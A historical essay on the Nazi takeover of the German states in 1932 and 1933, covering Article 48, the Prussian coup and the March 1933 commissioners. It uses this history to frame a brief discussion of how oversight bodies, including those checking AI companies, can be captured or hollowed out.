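# The Nazi takeover of the German states in 1933 and the capture of AI oversight bodies

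## Checks on the central government in Germany before 1932

Adolf Hitler's government, in office from 30 January 1933, ended the self-government of the German republic's 17 states. In March 1933 it replaced the state governments that the Nazis did not already control. In April it put permanent overseers above the state governments, and in January 1934 it abolished the state parliaments. The Nazis called this *Gleichschaltung* ("coordination"), a term that soon covered trade unions, newspapers and sports clubs as well. The states remained as administrative districts. The speed of the takeover is relevant to how long regulators, company boards and outside evaluators could keep checking the companies that develop artificial intelligence if someone powerful wanted them to stop.

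After Germany's defeat in the First World War and the revolution that followed, an elected assembly meeting in the town of Weimar adopted the republic's constitution in 1919. Germans still called the country the Reich, and the central government in Berlin was the Reich government. Voters elected a parliament, the Reichstag, and separately elected a president for a seven-year term. The president appointed the chancellor, who headed the government and had to resign if the Reichstag voted for it.

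### What the states controlled

Most of the states were older than the republic. They had been kingdoms, duchies and free cities within the German Empire, and became republics with their own parliaments in 1918 and 1919. Seven small states merged to form Thuringia in 1920. The 17 states that existed by 1929 were very unequal in size. Prussia had about two thirds of Germany's land and three fifths of its people, Bavaria was a distant second, and a few were hardly more than a town and its countryside. Article 17 of *The Reich Constitution of August 11th 1919* (1919) required each state to have a parliament elected by all adult men and women in a secret ballot, and a government with that parliament's confidence.

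On paper, the Reich had more lawmaking power than the states. It alone could legislate on foreign affairs, defence, currency, customs and the post, and it could also legislate on a long list of other subjects, from criminal law to the press and public health. The states could fill any gaps it left, but Reich law overrode any conflicting state law.

The states' main strength was that they carried out Reich laws. Article 14 left this work to state officials unless a law provided otherwise, so a minister in Berlin usually depended on Bavarian officials to get something done in Munich. The minister could issue general instructions and send inspectors to the Bavarian ministries, but needed those ministries' approval to inspect the offices below them. If the Reich and a state disagreed about how the state was applying a law, either could go to court.

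The states largely ran the schools, and the Reich could only set principles. The states also ran most of the courts, whose judges held office for life and could be removed only by a judicial decision. Most importantly, the states controlled the police. The Reich had no police force of its own, according to the entry on the Nazi seizure of power in the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns, an online encyclopedia of Bavarian history. In 1932 the Prussian interior minister commanded about 90,000 police officers, while the whole German army had 100,000 men. A chancellor who wanted to arrest opponents across the country needed the state interior ministers to cooperate, or had to replace them.

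The states were financially weak. Matthias Erzberger, the Reich finance minister, created a single tax administration and a national income tax in 1919 and 1920, and the states lost the financial independence they had under the Empire. He told the assembly that a unified tax system would be a step towards a unitary state.

The German states were governments rather than regulators. Bavarian ministers spent most of their time on roads, schools and budgets, and the Bavarian police had not been set up to supervise the chancellor. The states matter to oversight because they held powers that Berlin did not control, so they could refuse when the central government needed them to act. A regulator of AI companies has a much narrower job and no territory or police of its own.

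### The Reichsrat

The states also had a formal say in national legislation through a chamber called the Reichsrat. Each state government sent delegates, normally its own ministers or officials, who had to vote as that government instructed.

In the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, each state had one vote for every 700,000 inhabitants and at least one vote, but no state could hold more than two fifths of the total. The cap affected only Prussia, which by population would have had more than 60 per cent of the votes. In 1929 Prussia had 26 of the 66 votes and Bavaria had 11. Prussia's provinces, which were units of local self-government, chose half of its delegates, so the Prussian cabinet could not count on all 26 votes.

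The Reichsrat could delay a law and often stop it. It could object within two weeks of a vote in the Reichstag, which sent the law back to the Reichstag. If the two still disagreed, the president could call a referendum within three months; if he did not, the law failed. The Reichstag could override the objection with a two-thirds majority, though even then the president could put the law to a referendum instead of publishing it. Such a majority was hard to assemble in a parliament with many parties, so governing coalitions usually reached terms with the states before a vote. The Reichsrat also had to approve the administrative regulations under any Reich law that state officials carried out, which gave the state ministries influence over the details.

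The Reichsrat had limits that proved important later. A member of the Reich government chaired its sessions, and it had no part in emergency measures. Its delegates' only mandate came from their state governments, so whoever controlled enough of those governments also controlled the Reichsrat, without changing any of its rules.

### Article 48

Those measures rested on Article 48 of the constitution, which gave the president two separate powers. The first let him use the army to force a state to meet its obligations under the constitution or Reich law. The second let him take whatever steps were necessary to restore public safety and order if they were seriously disturbed or endangered. These steps could include using the army and suspending seven basic rights, among them personal liberty, free expression and freedom of assembly. Presidents came to read this second power as a right to issue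 decrees with the force of law.

The president's emergency powers were subject to safeguards. The chancellor or a minister had to countersign every order, and the president had to inform the Reichstag of emergency measures at once and withdraw them if it demanded. The constitution also called for a law to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one. The president could respond to a hostile vote by dissolving the Reichstag under Article 25 and calling new elections. Article 25 allowed this only once for the same reason, but a president could get around the limit by giving a different reason.

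Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was the republic's first president, used Article 48 heavily. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* counts 63 uses in 1923 and 1924 alone, a period of hyperinflation and attempted revolts, and adds that Ebert gave up the powers after a short time on each occasion. In one of these cases, in October 1923, Ebert removed the whole government of Saxony after its minister-president, Erich Zeigner, brought two Communists into the cabinet, according to the historical association Weimarer Republik's *Federal states*. Troops marched into Saxony to enforce the decision. This showed that a Reich president could remove a state government within days, even if it had the support of its parliament.

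Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal who became president in 1925, made an emergency power a routine way of governing. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget plans of the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, and Hindenburg issued them by decree. The Reichstag voted 236 to 221 to cancel the decree, as the constitution allowed, and Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag. The election that September greatly enlarged the Nazi and Communist groups, which made it even harder to form a majority.

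After that, chancellors governed without a majority and relied on the president to sign emergency decrees. *The Weimar Republic (1918–1933)*, a short history published by the Bundestag, today's German parliament, says that a "creeping process of constitutional change" at the Reichstag's expense began at this point. In 1930 the Reichstag sat on 94 days and passed 98 laws, and Hindenburg issued five emergency decrees. In 1932 it sat on 13 days and passed five laws, and he issued 60 decrees.

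### Caretaker governments

By 1932 many state parliaments were as deadlocked as the Reichstag, for a related reason. The Nazis and the Communists had won so many seats that the other parties either could not form a majority without one of them or could do so only by joining with an old enemy. In Prussia and Bavaria, a cabinet that had lost its majority stayed on as a caretaker government until parliament could agree on a successor.

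Bavaria had a caretaker government from 1930. Its minister-president, Heinrich Held, belonged to the Bavarian People's Party (BVP), a Catholic conservative party, and had been in office since 1924. The state election of 24 April 1932 did not produce a majority government. The BVP won 45 seats, the Nazi Party (NSDAP) 43, the Social Democrats (SPD) 20, the Bavarian Farmers' League 9 and the Communists 8.

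Two coalitions could have commanded a majority. The BVP and the SPD had 65 seats between them, just enough, but according to the Historisches Lexikon Bayerns neither side seriously considered it because the hostility between Catholic conservatives and socialists was so deep. The BVP and the Nazis together had 88. The BVP's chairman, Fritz Schäffer, was open to this, but Held would not work with Hitler's party and the BVP would not give the Nazis influence outside the law, so Held stayed in office.

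In Prussia's election on the same day, the Nazis won 162 of the 423 seats and the Communists 57. The two parties together held 52 per cent of the seats, and both wanted to end the republic, but they would not work with each other. The Social Democratic minister-president, Otto Braun, stayed on as a caretaker. The old Prussian parliament had recently changed its rules to require an absolute majority for a new minister-president, so Braun might stay indefinitely. Saxony, Hesse, Württemberg and Hamburg were in much the same position.

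These cabinets were lawful, and their ministers still signed orders and commanded the police, but they lacked majority support in their parliaments. This weakened them in disputes with Berlin, because opponents could say with some truth that they no longer represented the voters. The Reich government exploited this weakness when it removed Braun's cabinet in July 1932.

### The Nazi Party's regions

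After Hitler refounded the Nazi Party in February 1925, it divided Germany into regions called *Gaue*, each under a regional leader, the *Gauleiter*. There were 35 regions in 1928. Most of them followed the borders of Reichstag constituencies rather than state borders, because the party was by then mainly concerned with winning elections. Bavaria had six Gauleiter, but only a few had much influence with Hitler, including Adolf Wagner in Munich and Julius Streicher in Franconia.

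Hitler appointed the Gauleiter and could dismiss them at will, and nobody else could remove them. Early on, activists had often won their positions through local struggles, and Hitler's approval was a formality. By the end of the 1920s he had stopped members from choosing their own branch leaders. In 1929 the party added district leaders below the Gauleiter, which gave it a chain of command from Hitler down to the local branches. The Gauleiter had no direct authority over the SA, the party's uniformed street fighters, however. In July 1932 the party's organisation chief, Gregor Strasser, placed ten inspectors between the Gauleiter and Hitler, but Hitler scrapped the arrangement that December after Strasser resigned.

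Before the party won power, these regional leaders had no legal authority over anyone outside it and could not command police or spend public money. But many sat on town councils or led the Nazi group in a state parliament, so they knew the offices they might fill. In Oldenburg, where the Nazis won an outright majority in May 1932, the Gauleiter became minister-president in June, and Thuringia's Gauleiter did the same in August. By January 1933 the party ran five state governments. In the other states, unlike Hindenburg's chancellors, it had a regional organisation whose leaders owed their positions to Hitler and were ready to enter government.

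### Capture, hollowing-out and the four powers of an overseer

An oversight body is an institution that checks someone else's use of power. Examples include parliaments, courts, audit offices, regulators, company boards and the outside evaluators who test AI systems. These bodies can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse.

An institution is captured when it comes to serve the people it should be checking. This can happen through force, the power to appoint its members, money, or dependence on the other side's goodwill. The Reichsrat was open to capture through appointments, because a change of government in the states changed its members. An institution is hollowed out when it stays in place, often with the same staff, but its decisions stop having any effect. The Reichstag was well on the way to this by 1932. Its members were as free as ever to oppose the chancellor, but the country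 was run by decree for most of the year.

A company auditor, who examines a firm's books for its shareholders, shows what an overseer needs to be effective. In most large companies the shareholders vote on the auditor's appointment, so the managers do not simply pick their own examiner. The auditor can demand ledgers, contracts and bank records, and can question staff. The auditor's opinion goes to the shareholders in the annual report, and the managers may not rewrite it. If the opinion is bad, the board must correct the accounts, or a regulator or stock exchange steps in.

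Those are the four powers of an overseer: independent appointment, access to what it must examine, freedom to report to someone independent, and someone obliged to act on its findings. Auditors have failed for lack of each one. A chief executive who can quietly replace the auditor will tend to get a lenient one, and an honest auditor without the bank records can only check whether the managers' account is consistent. The last power is the easiest to overlook, because an overseer without it can go on producing careful, accurate reports for years that nobody has to act on.

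By this standard the Reichsrat of the 1920s did well. State governments with their own voters chose its members, and Reich ministers had to keep it informed about the administration. Its full sessions were normally public. If the government introduced a bill that the Reichsrat opposed, it had to send the Reichsrat's objections to the Reichstag with the bill, and the Reichstag needed a two-thirds majority to override a formal veto. But emergency decrees never came before the Reichsrat. Only the Reichstag could cancel them, and when it did so in July 1930, the president dissolved it.

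## The removal of the Prussian government, July 1932 to February 1933

Franz von Papen, a conservative Catholic nobleman but not a Nazi, became chancellor on 1 June 1932. Until that spring he had sat in the Prussian parliament for the Centre Party, the main Catholic party. His cabinet of nationalists and men without a party had almost no support in the Reichstag, so he depended on Hindenburg's emergency decrees, as Brüning had. On 20 July he used one to remove Otto Braun's caretaker government in Prussia and take over its powers himself. When Hitler became chancellor six months later, the Reich government already controlled the police in Prussia, Germany's largest state.

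### The decision and the pretext

Papen wanted one government in Berlin instead of two. Under the Empire the chancellor had normally been Prussia's minister-president as well, and Papen hoped to restore that link as part of a more authoritarian constitution. He also needed the Nazis to tolerate his cabinet. His defence minister, General Kurt von Schleicher, had bargained with them for this. A promise to change the government in Prussia was probably one of the main things that won them over (Beck, *The Death of the Prussian Republic*, 1959). In mid-June Papen also lifted a ban on the SA. Between then and 20 July, 99 people died in political violence and 1,125 were injured.

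The cabinet decided to act against Prussia before it had settled on a reason. On 11 July the interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, told his colleagues that the right moment had come because the Prussian police were too busy fighting Nazis to deal with Communists, though he had opened the discussion by reporting that Prussia was applying the Reich's emergency decrees satisfactorily. The justice minister suggested using Prussia's budget deficit as the grounds. The Reich had helped to cause that deficit by cancelling a promise to buy 100 million marks' worth of bank shares from Prussia, and Braun's ministers had already closed it with a tax on slaughtered cattle and cuts to officials' pay. Then Rudolf Diels, a junior official in the Prussian interior ministry, reported that a senior colleague had talked to two Communist deputies about an alliance. Beck thinks the story very unlikely.

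Hindenburg signed the decrees needed for the coup on 14 July and left them undated so that Papen could choose the day, according to Messer's legal study *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten betreffend die Wiederherstellung der öffentlichen Sicherheit und Ordnung* (1988). Beck dates Hindenburg's approval to 16 July. Both dates are before the violence that Papen used to justify the coup. On Sunday 17 July the SA marched through Altona, a Prussian city beside Hamburg, into working-class streets where the Communists were strong. Shots came from the rooftops and a street battle followed. Nineteen people died in political violence across Germany that day, most of them in Altona.

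Papen presented Altona as proof that the Prussian police could not or would not keep order. The violence was serious, and Beck accepts that no orderly state could have tolerated it. But he doubts that it was mainly a Prussian problem, or that weakness in Braun's government caused it. Prussia's lawyers later argued in court that Papen had set off the violence by lifting the ban on the SA.

### 20 July 1932

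Papen invited three Prussian ministers to the Reich chancellery for ten o'clock that morning. They were Carl Severing, the Social Democratic interior minister, Heinrich Hirtsiefer, who was standing in for Braun during his sick leave, and Otto Klepper, the finance minister. Papen's office had told them the meeting was about finance and agriculture. Instead, Papen told them that the president had made him Reich commissioner for Prussia.

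The first decree appointed the chancellor as commissioner "for the time this ordinance is valid" (legal scholar Tschentscher's English version, *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order*). It allowed him to dismiss the Prussian ministers, do the minister-president's job himself and put others in charge of the ministries. It cited the president's two powers under Article 48, to force a state to meet its obligations and to restore public order. Before using the first power, the Reich would normally have sent Prussia a formal list of its failings, but it had not done so. A second decree put Berlin and the surrounding province of Brandenburg under military rule, with General Gerd von Rundstedt in command.

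Severing replied that he would yield only to force, but little was needed. At eleven Rundstedt telephoned Albert Grzesinski, Berlin's police chief, and told him to hand over his powers. Grzesinski stalled and consulted Severing, who by Grzesinski's account advised him to comply. In the afternoon soldiers arrested Grzesinski, his deputy Bernhard Weiss and the commander of the uniformed police. They were released that evening after promising in writing to give up their posts. Severing had meanwhile met Franz Bracht, the mayor of Essen and Papen's choice to run the interior ministry, and agreed to leave at eight that evening after a show of force, which consisted of the new police chief and two officers. Papen summoned the remaining ministers to a cabinet meeting as if he were the minister-president, and dismissed them when they ignored the summons.

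The purge of the administration began at once. By 22 July Papen and his commissioners had removed four of Prussia's provincial governors, at least six district heads, and the police chiefs of eight cities, including Kiel, Cologne and Altona. They also removed several top civil servants in the ministries. According to the historian Helmut Heiber, whom Messer cites, the commissioners suspended or put on leave 105 senior officials in the days after the coup. Most of the replacements were conservative nationalists. In the same week Bracht allowed Prussian civil servants to join the Nazi Party, which Braun's government had forbidden.

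### Why the Social Democrats did not resist

Severing had about 16,500 uniformed police officers in Berlin, where the army had few troops that day. Berlin's police commanders briefly hoped to use their officers, but the Social Democratic leadership had decided on 16 July not to resist by force. Neither the party nor the trade unions called a strike.

The Social Democratic leaders had strong practical reasons not to resist. The army had heavier weapons than the police, and the president had signed the decree removing the Prussian government, so police officers who fought would have faced treason charges. If Severing had called out the Reichsbanner, the republican parties' own uniformed association, Papen could have used the SA against it. A general strike had helped to defeat an attempted right-wing coup in Berlin in March 1920, but jobs were much easier to find then. By 1932 unemployment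 had risen as high as six million, and strikers had reason to fear that others would take their places. Beck adds that ordinary party members seemed to oppose a strike, and that the leaders feared the Communists would gain most from an uprising. The leaders also believed in government by law, and using force against a presidential decree would have meant giving up the principle they were defending.

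They expected the courts and the voters to undo the coup. A Reichstag election was due on 31 July, eleven days away, and they hoped the coup would alarm people about the right. Instead the Nazis went from 107 seats to 230, and the Social Democrats lost ten.

Younger party members thought their leaders had thrown away the last chance to save the republic. Klepper later claimed to have had a plan to turn the Reichsbanner into emergency police and arrest both the Reich cabinet and the Nazi leaders. Beck does not believe him, but points out that Schleicher backed away from civil war five months later, against opponents who were less organised and worse armed than the Prussian police, so Papen's government might have backed down. Armed resistance would probably still have failed, but by refusing it, the Prussian cabinet left itself wholly dependent on a court that could not act quickly enough.

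### The ruling of 25 October 1932

On the evening of the coup, Prussia's petition reached the State Court in Leipzig, which settled disputes between the Reich and the states. The Prussian ministers first asked for an interim order barring Papen from acting as commissioner until the final judgment. At the hearing they asked only to keep their titles, to stop Papen's men from speaking for Prussia in the Reichsrat, and to block permanent dismissals and appointments. The judges refused on 25 July, saying that dividing authority in Prussia between two sets of people would cause confusion in the life of the state.

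The case took three more months, during which Papen's commissioners kept replacing officials and abolished 58 county governments. Hindenburg had dissolved the Reichstag in June, so it could not use its power to cancel the decree. The committee that represented the Reichstag between elections demanded that Papen withdraw the decree, but his government replied that only the full Reichstag could demand this.

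The other states were more of an obstacle. At a conference in Stuttgart on 23 July the southern governments protested, and Papen assured them that he did not intend to destroy the federal system. When the Reichsrat met on 3 August, the commissioner's delegates could not get in. Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden and others said they were attending only because Prussia's place was empty, and that the chamber should deal only with urgent business until the court had ruled. Bavaria and Baden also joined the case, because the Reich could do to them whatever it could do to Prussia.

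The judges heard six days of argument in October. Carl Schmitt, a prominent law professor who favoured strong presidential power, was one of the Reich's advocates, and Gerhard Anschütz, a leading authority on the constitution, spoke for Prussia. The court ruled on 25 October and gave each side part of what it wanted.

The judges found no proof that Prussia's ministers had failed in their duties to the Reich, so Hindenburg should not have used the first power in Article 48. They also held that he could not take away the ministers' right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat and the Reichstag, or in dealings with its own parliament and with other states. Braun and his colleagues were therefore still Prussia's lawful government.

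The judges accepted that public order had been in danger, which justified using the second power in Article 48, and they upheld the appointment of a commissioner who could temporarily take over the ministers' functions. The Reich's commissioners therefore kept control of the police and ministries and the power to hire and dismiss officials.

Observers disagreed about who had won. The Spectator (1932), a British weekly, wrote that the ruling had damaged the Reich government's prestige. *Reich and Prussia* (1932), a report from Berlin in New Zealand's Northern Advocate, described "three distinct governments, side by side": the Reich cabinet, the commissioners and Braun's ministers. *October 1932*, a chronology by the Weimarer Republik association, concludes that the ruling in effect validated the coup. The constitutional historian Ernst Rudolf Huber feared at the time that the judges had endangered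 the Reich's supremacy, but later decided that the Reich had won, because Braun's remaining rights were largely ceremonial.

Huber's later view is the better one, because the commissioners kept everything that made Prussia powerful. The judges had upheld the measures taken under the decree, so the dismissed police chiefs and governors did not return. The judges had also warned that the president could remove the ministers completely if they exceeded the rights the ruling left them, a threat Messer compares to the sword of Damocles. The commissioners had much less to fear, because under Article 19 of the constitution the president enforced the court's judgments, and Hindenburg had signed the decree that put them in office.

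In October the judges imposed the same division of authority they had called unworkable in July. Messer defends them, arguing that an interim order and a final judgment serve different purposes. Huber gives a political explanation. He argues that the judges would very probably have refused to divide authority in October too if Papen had come out of the July election stronger.

### Braun's cabinet as an overseer

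After the ruling, Braun's ministers met weekly but could no longer govern. They could still watch the commissioners and object, so their position can fairly be judged by the four powers of an overseer.

The Prussian ministers were appointed independently, since they owed their offices to the Prussian parliament. The judges had confirmed that Papen could not replace them, although the ministers risked removal if they overstepped. They had poor access to information because the commissioners controlled the files and the staff, and a minister could not order an official to produce a document. Their strongest power was the freedom to report, because they could speak in the Prussian parliament and the Reichsrat and the commissioners could not stop them.

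But nobody who heard them had to act. In late August the Prussian parliament had already condemned the commissioner, with the votes of Nazis, Communists, Social Democrats and the Centre, and had told civil servants that they need not obey him, but he stayed in office. The Reichsrat still had no say over emergency decrees, and a Reichstag that voted to cancel one risked dissolution, as had happened in 1930. Braun's cabinet remained the lawful government of Prussia but had little power left.

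### The decree of 6 February 1933

Schleicher replaced Papen as chancellor in December 1932 and took over as commissioner. The July decree had made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia, so Hitler's appointment on 30 January 1933 would have given him the post. Hindenburg prevented this with a decree of 31 January, backdated by a day. Tschentscher's *Ordinance of the President About the Commissioner for the State of Prussia* records the transfer of the commissioner's powers to Papen, by then Hitler's vice-chancellor. A conservative was therefore formally in charge of Prussia, but Hermann Göring, one of Hitler's closest associates, ran the Prussian interior ministry as a commissioner under Papen and gave orders to the police himself. On 22 February he made SA men auxiliary police.

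Hitler wanted Prussia to hold new elections on 5 March, the same day as the Reichstag election, but Braun's cabinet still had a say in dissolving the Prussian parliament. Dissolution required a majority of three office-holders, one of them the minister-president, and Braun refused to agree to it.

On 6 February Hindenburg transferred the ministers' remaining rights to Papen. The decree, as given in Tschentscher's *Ordinance of the President to Restore Organized Government in Prussia*, blamed Prussia's response to the October ruling for "a confusion in governmental life". In July 1932 the judges had used almost the same German words to explain why they would not divide authority. Hindenburg based the decree on his power to punish a state for breaching its duties, though the judges had found its earlier use against Prussia unjustified. Papen countersigned the decree on Hitler's behalf, approving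 the transfer of powers to himself. The Prussian parliament was dissolved the same day, with Papen casting Braun's vote. Braun complained to the State Court on 7 February, but the court stopped functioning that month.

### How much the coup decided

Beck argues that the fall of democratic Prussia made the end of German democracy possible. The evidence is strong for Prussia itself. Without the coup, Severing would still have been in charge of the country's largest police force when Hitler became chancellor, and Hitler would have had to remove him. Instead, Göring took over a force whose republican commanders had been gone for six months, and an office from which he could issue orders on his first day.

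Messer lists keeping the Nazis out of power in Prussia among the aims of Papen's coup, and in particular preventing Göring's election as minister-president. This worked for six months, because a Nazi coalition in the Prussian parliament would have won only the ceremonial rights that Braun held, while the commissioners had all the other powers. But the arrangement depended entirely on who was chancellor, and it worked against its makers once Hindenburg appointed Hitler.

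The coup mattered less as a legal precedent than it seems to. Wilhelm Frick, Hitler's interior minister, referred to one of the decrees of 20 July 1932 when the cabinet discussed the Reichstag Fire Decree, which was issued on 28 February 1933 after the parliament building burned. But Raithel and Strenge (2000), in *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*, traced the method back to a model decree for suspending basic rights and transferring executive power, which the Justice Ministry had drafted in 1919. By 1921 Ebert had signed more than a dozen decrees that did both, mostly for single districts or regions. The Fire Decree went further than Papen's because it let the Reich government decide for itself that a state was failing to keep order and then take over that state's powers, without a new presidential decree each time.

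The coup did not give Hitler control of Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden, Hesse or Saxony, which Papen had left alone even though some of them also had caretaker governments. In February 1933 their police still took orders from non-Nazi ministers, and the October ruling had confirmed that an emergency decree could not take away a state's votes in the Reichsrat. Hitler's government removed those ministers in March, using the Fire Decree and the SA.

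## How the remaining state governments fell in March 1933

By the middle of March 1933 the governments of Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden, Saxony, Hesse and the port cities of Hamburg, Bremen and Lübeck had all fallen. Hitler's government used one sentence of the Reichstag Fire Decree to put its own commissioners in charge of the police, while the SA filled the streets outside the ministries.

### Section 2 of the Reichstag Fire Decree

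The Reichstag building burned on the evening of 27 February, six days before a Reichstag election. The police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutch left-wing radical, and historians still dispute whether he acted alone. Nazi leaders blamed the Communist Party and ordered the arrest of its deputies and officials that night. Frick brought a draft decree to the cabinet the next day, and Hindenburg signed it that evening.

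The decree's stated purpose was to ward off Communist violence. Section 1 suspended the basic rights listed in Article 48, and the police could now hold opponents without a court's approval. If a state did not take the measures needed to restore public security and order, Section 2 allowed the Reich government "to that extent" to temporarily exercise the powers of the state's highest authority (German text in NS-Dokumentationszentrum Rheinland-Pfalz, *Verordnung des Reichspräsidenten zum Schutz von Volk und Staat*, 1933). Section 3 required state and local officials to obey the resulting orders. Section 4 set a penalty of at least a month in prison or a fine of up to 15,000 marks for anyone who disobeyed.

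On paper, this power was temporary, covered only public order and applied only when a state had failed to act. But the Reich government judged for itself whether a state had failed. It did not have to produce evidence or warn the state first, and the state had no right of appeal.

Frick's draft had gone further and given the power to himself as interior minister. In the cabinet Papen objected that the southern states would resist, and Hitler replied that the clause was only a precaution. Johannes Popitz, who was running the Prussian finance ministry, had the words "to that extent" added. In the afternoon Papen proposed that the president decide each case, and warned that the Bavarians might otherwise proclaim their crown prince, Rupprecht, king. The defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, played down the danger. Papen then settled for changing "Reich minister of the interior" to "Reich government".

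Papen apparently hoped that this would give him some influence over how Frick used section 2. Raithel and Strenge call the hope illusory. Although conservatives held most of the cabinet seats, the ministers agreed on 7 March to intervene in Saxony, Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden. Frick issued the orders, in Bavaria's case supposedly without telling Hitler or Hindenburg.

Meanwhile Berlin reassured the states. Held, the Bavarian minister-president, heard about the draft decree around midday on 28 February and telegraphed Hindenburg that Bavaria gave no cause for emergency measures. Hindenburg answered that evening that he intended only a special decree against Communist activities. Frick told Bavaria's representative in Berlin that the decree would make Reich commissioners unnecessary. Officials told the press that section 2 had nothing to do with commissioners, and the decree did not mention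 "Reich commissioner". The Frankfurter Zeitung, a leading liberal newspaper, read section 2 as essentially a warning to the states.

Frick may not have planned the March takeovers when he drafted the decree. In *Der Reichstagsbrand und seine politischen Folgen* (1964), Mommsen argued that the Nazis owed many of their successes to hasty improvisation. Raithel and Strenge think Mommsen overstated this, because Frick's officials had a stock of earlier decrees to copy. The ministry's files on the drafting have not survived. But Frick had openly threatened the states with commissioners several times since 30 January, notably in a speech in Hamburg on 23 February, so his assurances five days later deserved little trust.

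### Crowds, telegrams and commissioners

On 5 March the Nazis won 43.9 per cent of the vote in the Reichstag election, and their nationalist allies won another 8 per cent. The southern states were not electing their parliaments that day, so the result had no legal effect on their governments. The Nazis still demanded that those governments resign.

In one state capital after another, SA men gathered outside public buildings and raised swastika flags on them. If the state ministers left the flags up, they showed that they no longer controlled their own offices, but sending the police to remove them risked a street battle that would have given Frick his evidence of disorder. Frick then declared that the state government could no longer guarantee public order and appointed a commissioner, usually a local Nazi leader, to run the police. The commissioner brought SA men into the police and used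 his control of it to push out the ministers. *1933* (Frei, 2014) describes a rapid interplay of dictatorial measures from above and terror from below.

The state governments could not turn to the army for protection from the Nazis. Blomberg told his commanders on 1 March that SA squads were marching and killing people and that this was unavoidable. According to a general's notes, he wanted the troops to stay out of it and show the nationalist parties "benevolent neutrality".

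| State | Dates | Pretext or occasion | Who took the police | What happened to the old government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | 5–8 March | Resignation of the Social Democratic senators | Local Nazis | City parliament elected a coalition on 8 March |
| Bremen | 6 March | Dispute over flying the swastika flag | Richard Markert, a local Nazi | Resigned |
| Württemberg | 8–15 March | Public order | Dietrich von Jagow, an SA leader | Protested; parliament elected a Nazi successor on 15 March |
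| Baden | 8–11 March | Public order "no longer guaranteed" | Robert Wagner, the Gauleiter | Resigned on 10 March; Wagner deposed it on 11 March |
| Bavaria | 9–16 March | Alleged unrest in Munich | Franz von Epp, a Nazi member of the Reichstag | Refused to go; Epp took over on 16 March |

Saxony, Hesse, Lübeck and Schaumburg-Lippe fell during the same days. Saxony's commissioner was another SA leader, Manfred von Killinger. *All Germany Cowed* (Papers Past), a press cable sent from Berlin on 10 March, reported that the Nazis had seized power in the states they did not already control.

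During the takeovers, the SA first supplied the crowds that made a state look ungovernable, then the auxiliary police who kept order for the new rulers. In Bavaria, its leaders went on to supervise the civil service.

### Hamburg and Württemberg: takeovers with a parliamentary vote

Hamburg's takeover looked the most like an ordinary change of government. After the Social Democratic members of the city government (the Senate) resigned and the Nazis gained control of the police, the city parliament (the Bürgerschaft) elected a new Senate on 8 March. Its members came from the Nazi Party, two liberal parties, the German Nationalists and the Stahlhelm, a nationalist veterans' league. According to Lernwerkstatt Neuengamme's *Die Gleichschaltung Hamburgs*, the Nazis held six of the twelve seats.

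The Nazis had won only 38.9 per cent of Hamburg's vote on 5 March, yet they received half the seats in the new Senate and the most important posts. Nazi senators ran the police and the courts, while their partners ran finance, schools, building and labour. Those partners did nothing to slow the Nazis down. Within weeks the Senate had brought every public authority in the city into line and had either suppressed private associations or turned them into Nazi auxiliaries. Prussia's ministers had challenged their removal from office in 1932, but opponents in Hamburg had no similar case because the Bürgerschaft had voted for the new Senate.

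In Württemberg the Reich government appointed a commissioner before the vote. Eugen Bolz of the Catholic Centre Party led a caretaker government in Stuttgart. At a rally on 6 March Wilhelm Murr, the Gauleiter, demanded Bolz's resignation, and the next day the Nazis raised the swastika over the parliament building. On 8 March Jagow became Reich commissioner for the police. Bolz's cabinet protested to Hindenburg, without success, that the conditions for using the decree did not exist in Württemberg. Its appeal to the State Court, where the education minister, Wilhelm Bazille, called the appointment an "enormous violation of law", also failed.

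The parliament was due to elect a new state president, the head of Württemberg's government, on 11 March. Jagow, whom Frick had appointed commissioner to protect public order, postponed the vote for "security reasons", but his real motive was to obstruct his own Gauleiter, Murr. According to Bacher and Braun's *Die nationalsozialistische Machtübernahme in Württemberg*, the Nazi Party was divided over the post. Jagow and the SA wanted Christian Mergenthaler, the party's best-known speaker in the parliament, instead of Murr, who belonged to the rival SS. Hitler decided in Murr's favour after long talks in Munich.

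On 15 March the Württemberg parliament elected Murr state president by 36 votes to 13. Only the Social Democrats voted against him. The Centre and the left-liberal Democrats, with 19 votes between them, abstained, and the new rulers had already shut out the Communists. By then the police, who took their orders from Murr's party, had arrested many opponents and seized newspaper publishing houses.

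### Baden: a government with a majority

Unlike Bolz's and Held's governments, Baden's had a parliamentary majority, though only just. The Social Democrats had left the coalition in November 1932 over a treaty with the Catholic Church. That left the Centre and two smaller parties with 44 of the 88 seats, and the parliament's president had the casting vote in a tie. The Nazis had won only six seats, because Baden had last elected its parliament in October 1929, before the worst of the depression. In the Reichstag election of 5 March 1933 they took 45.4 per cent of Baden's vote.

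Josef Schmitt, the state president, told the parliament on 3 February that only the government and its police would keep order in the streets. Over the next weeks his government repeatedly gave way. Hoping to avoid a clash with Frick, it banned newspapers, which angered its own Catholic supporters. On 22 February it allowed all officials, including police officers, to join the Nazi Party, and Nazi policemen soon began to organise. Six days later the police band asked to march in a Nazi torchlight procession. Rather than forbid it, the ministers kept the entire force on standby until the election so that the band could not go.

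On 6 March Walter Köhler, the acting Gauleiter, demanded the government's immediate resignation, and his followers put up swastika flags in Karlsruhe, the capital. The ministers ordered officials to remove party flags from state buildings. The interior minister, Erwin Umhauer, then agreed with the Nazis that the flags already flying could stay until that night if no more went up. About 100 SA men nevertheless marched to the parliament and raised another there. They took it down at about 6 p.m. with a ceremonial parade. Schmitt had stationed police with rifles in his ministry, but one of his senior officials later wrote that no policeman would have used them.

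The Centre and the Nazis began coalition talks the next day. On 8 March Köhler offered the Centre one ministry in a government that the Nazis and German Nationalists would control. Ernst Föhr, negotiating for the Centre, said he had to consult his party, but he never had the chance. Hitler's cabinet had decided on 7 March to intervene in Baden, and Joseph Goebbels, the party's propaganda chief, wrote in his diary that day that Baden was next. Engehausen, in *Die nationalsozialistische Machtübernahme in Baden*, quotes the telegram that Frick sent on the evening of 8 March. Frick wrote only that the "reshaping of political conditions in Germany" meant that Baden's government could no longer guarantee order, and he mentioned no riot or Communist plot.

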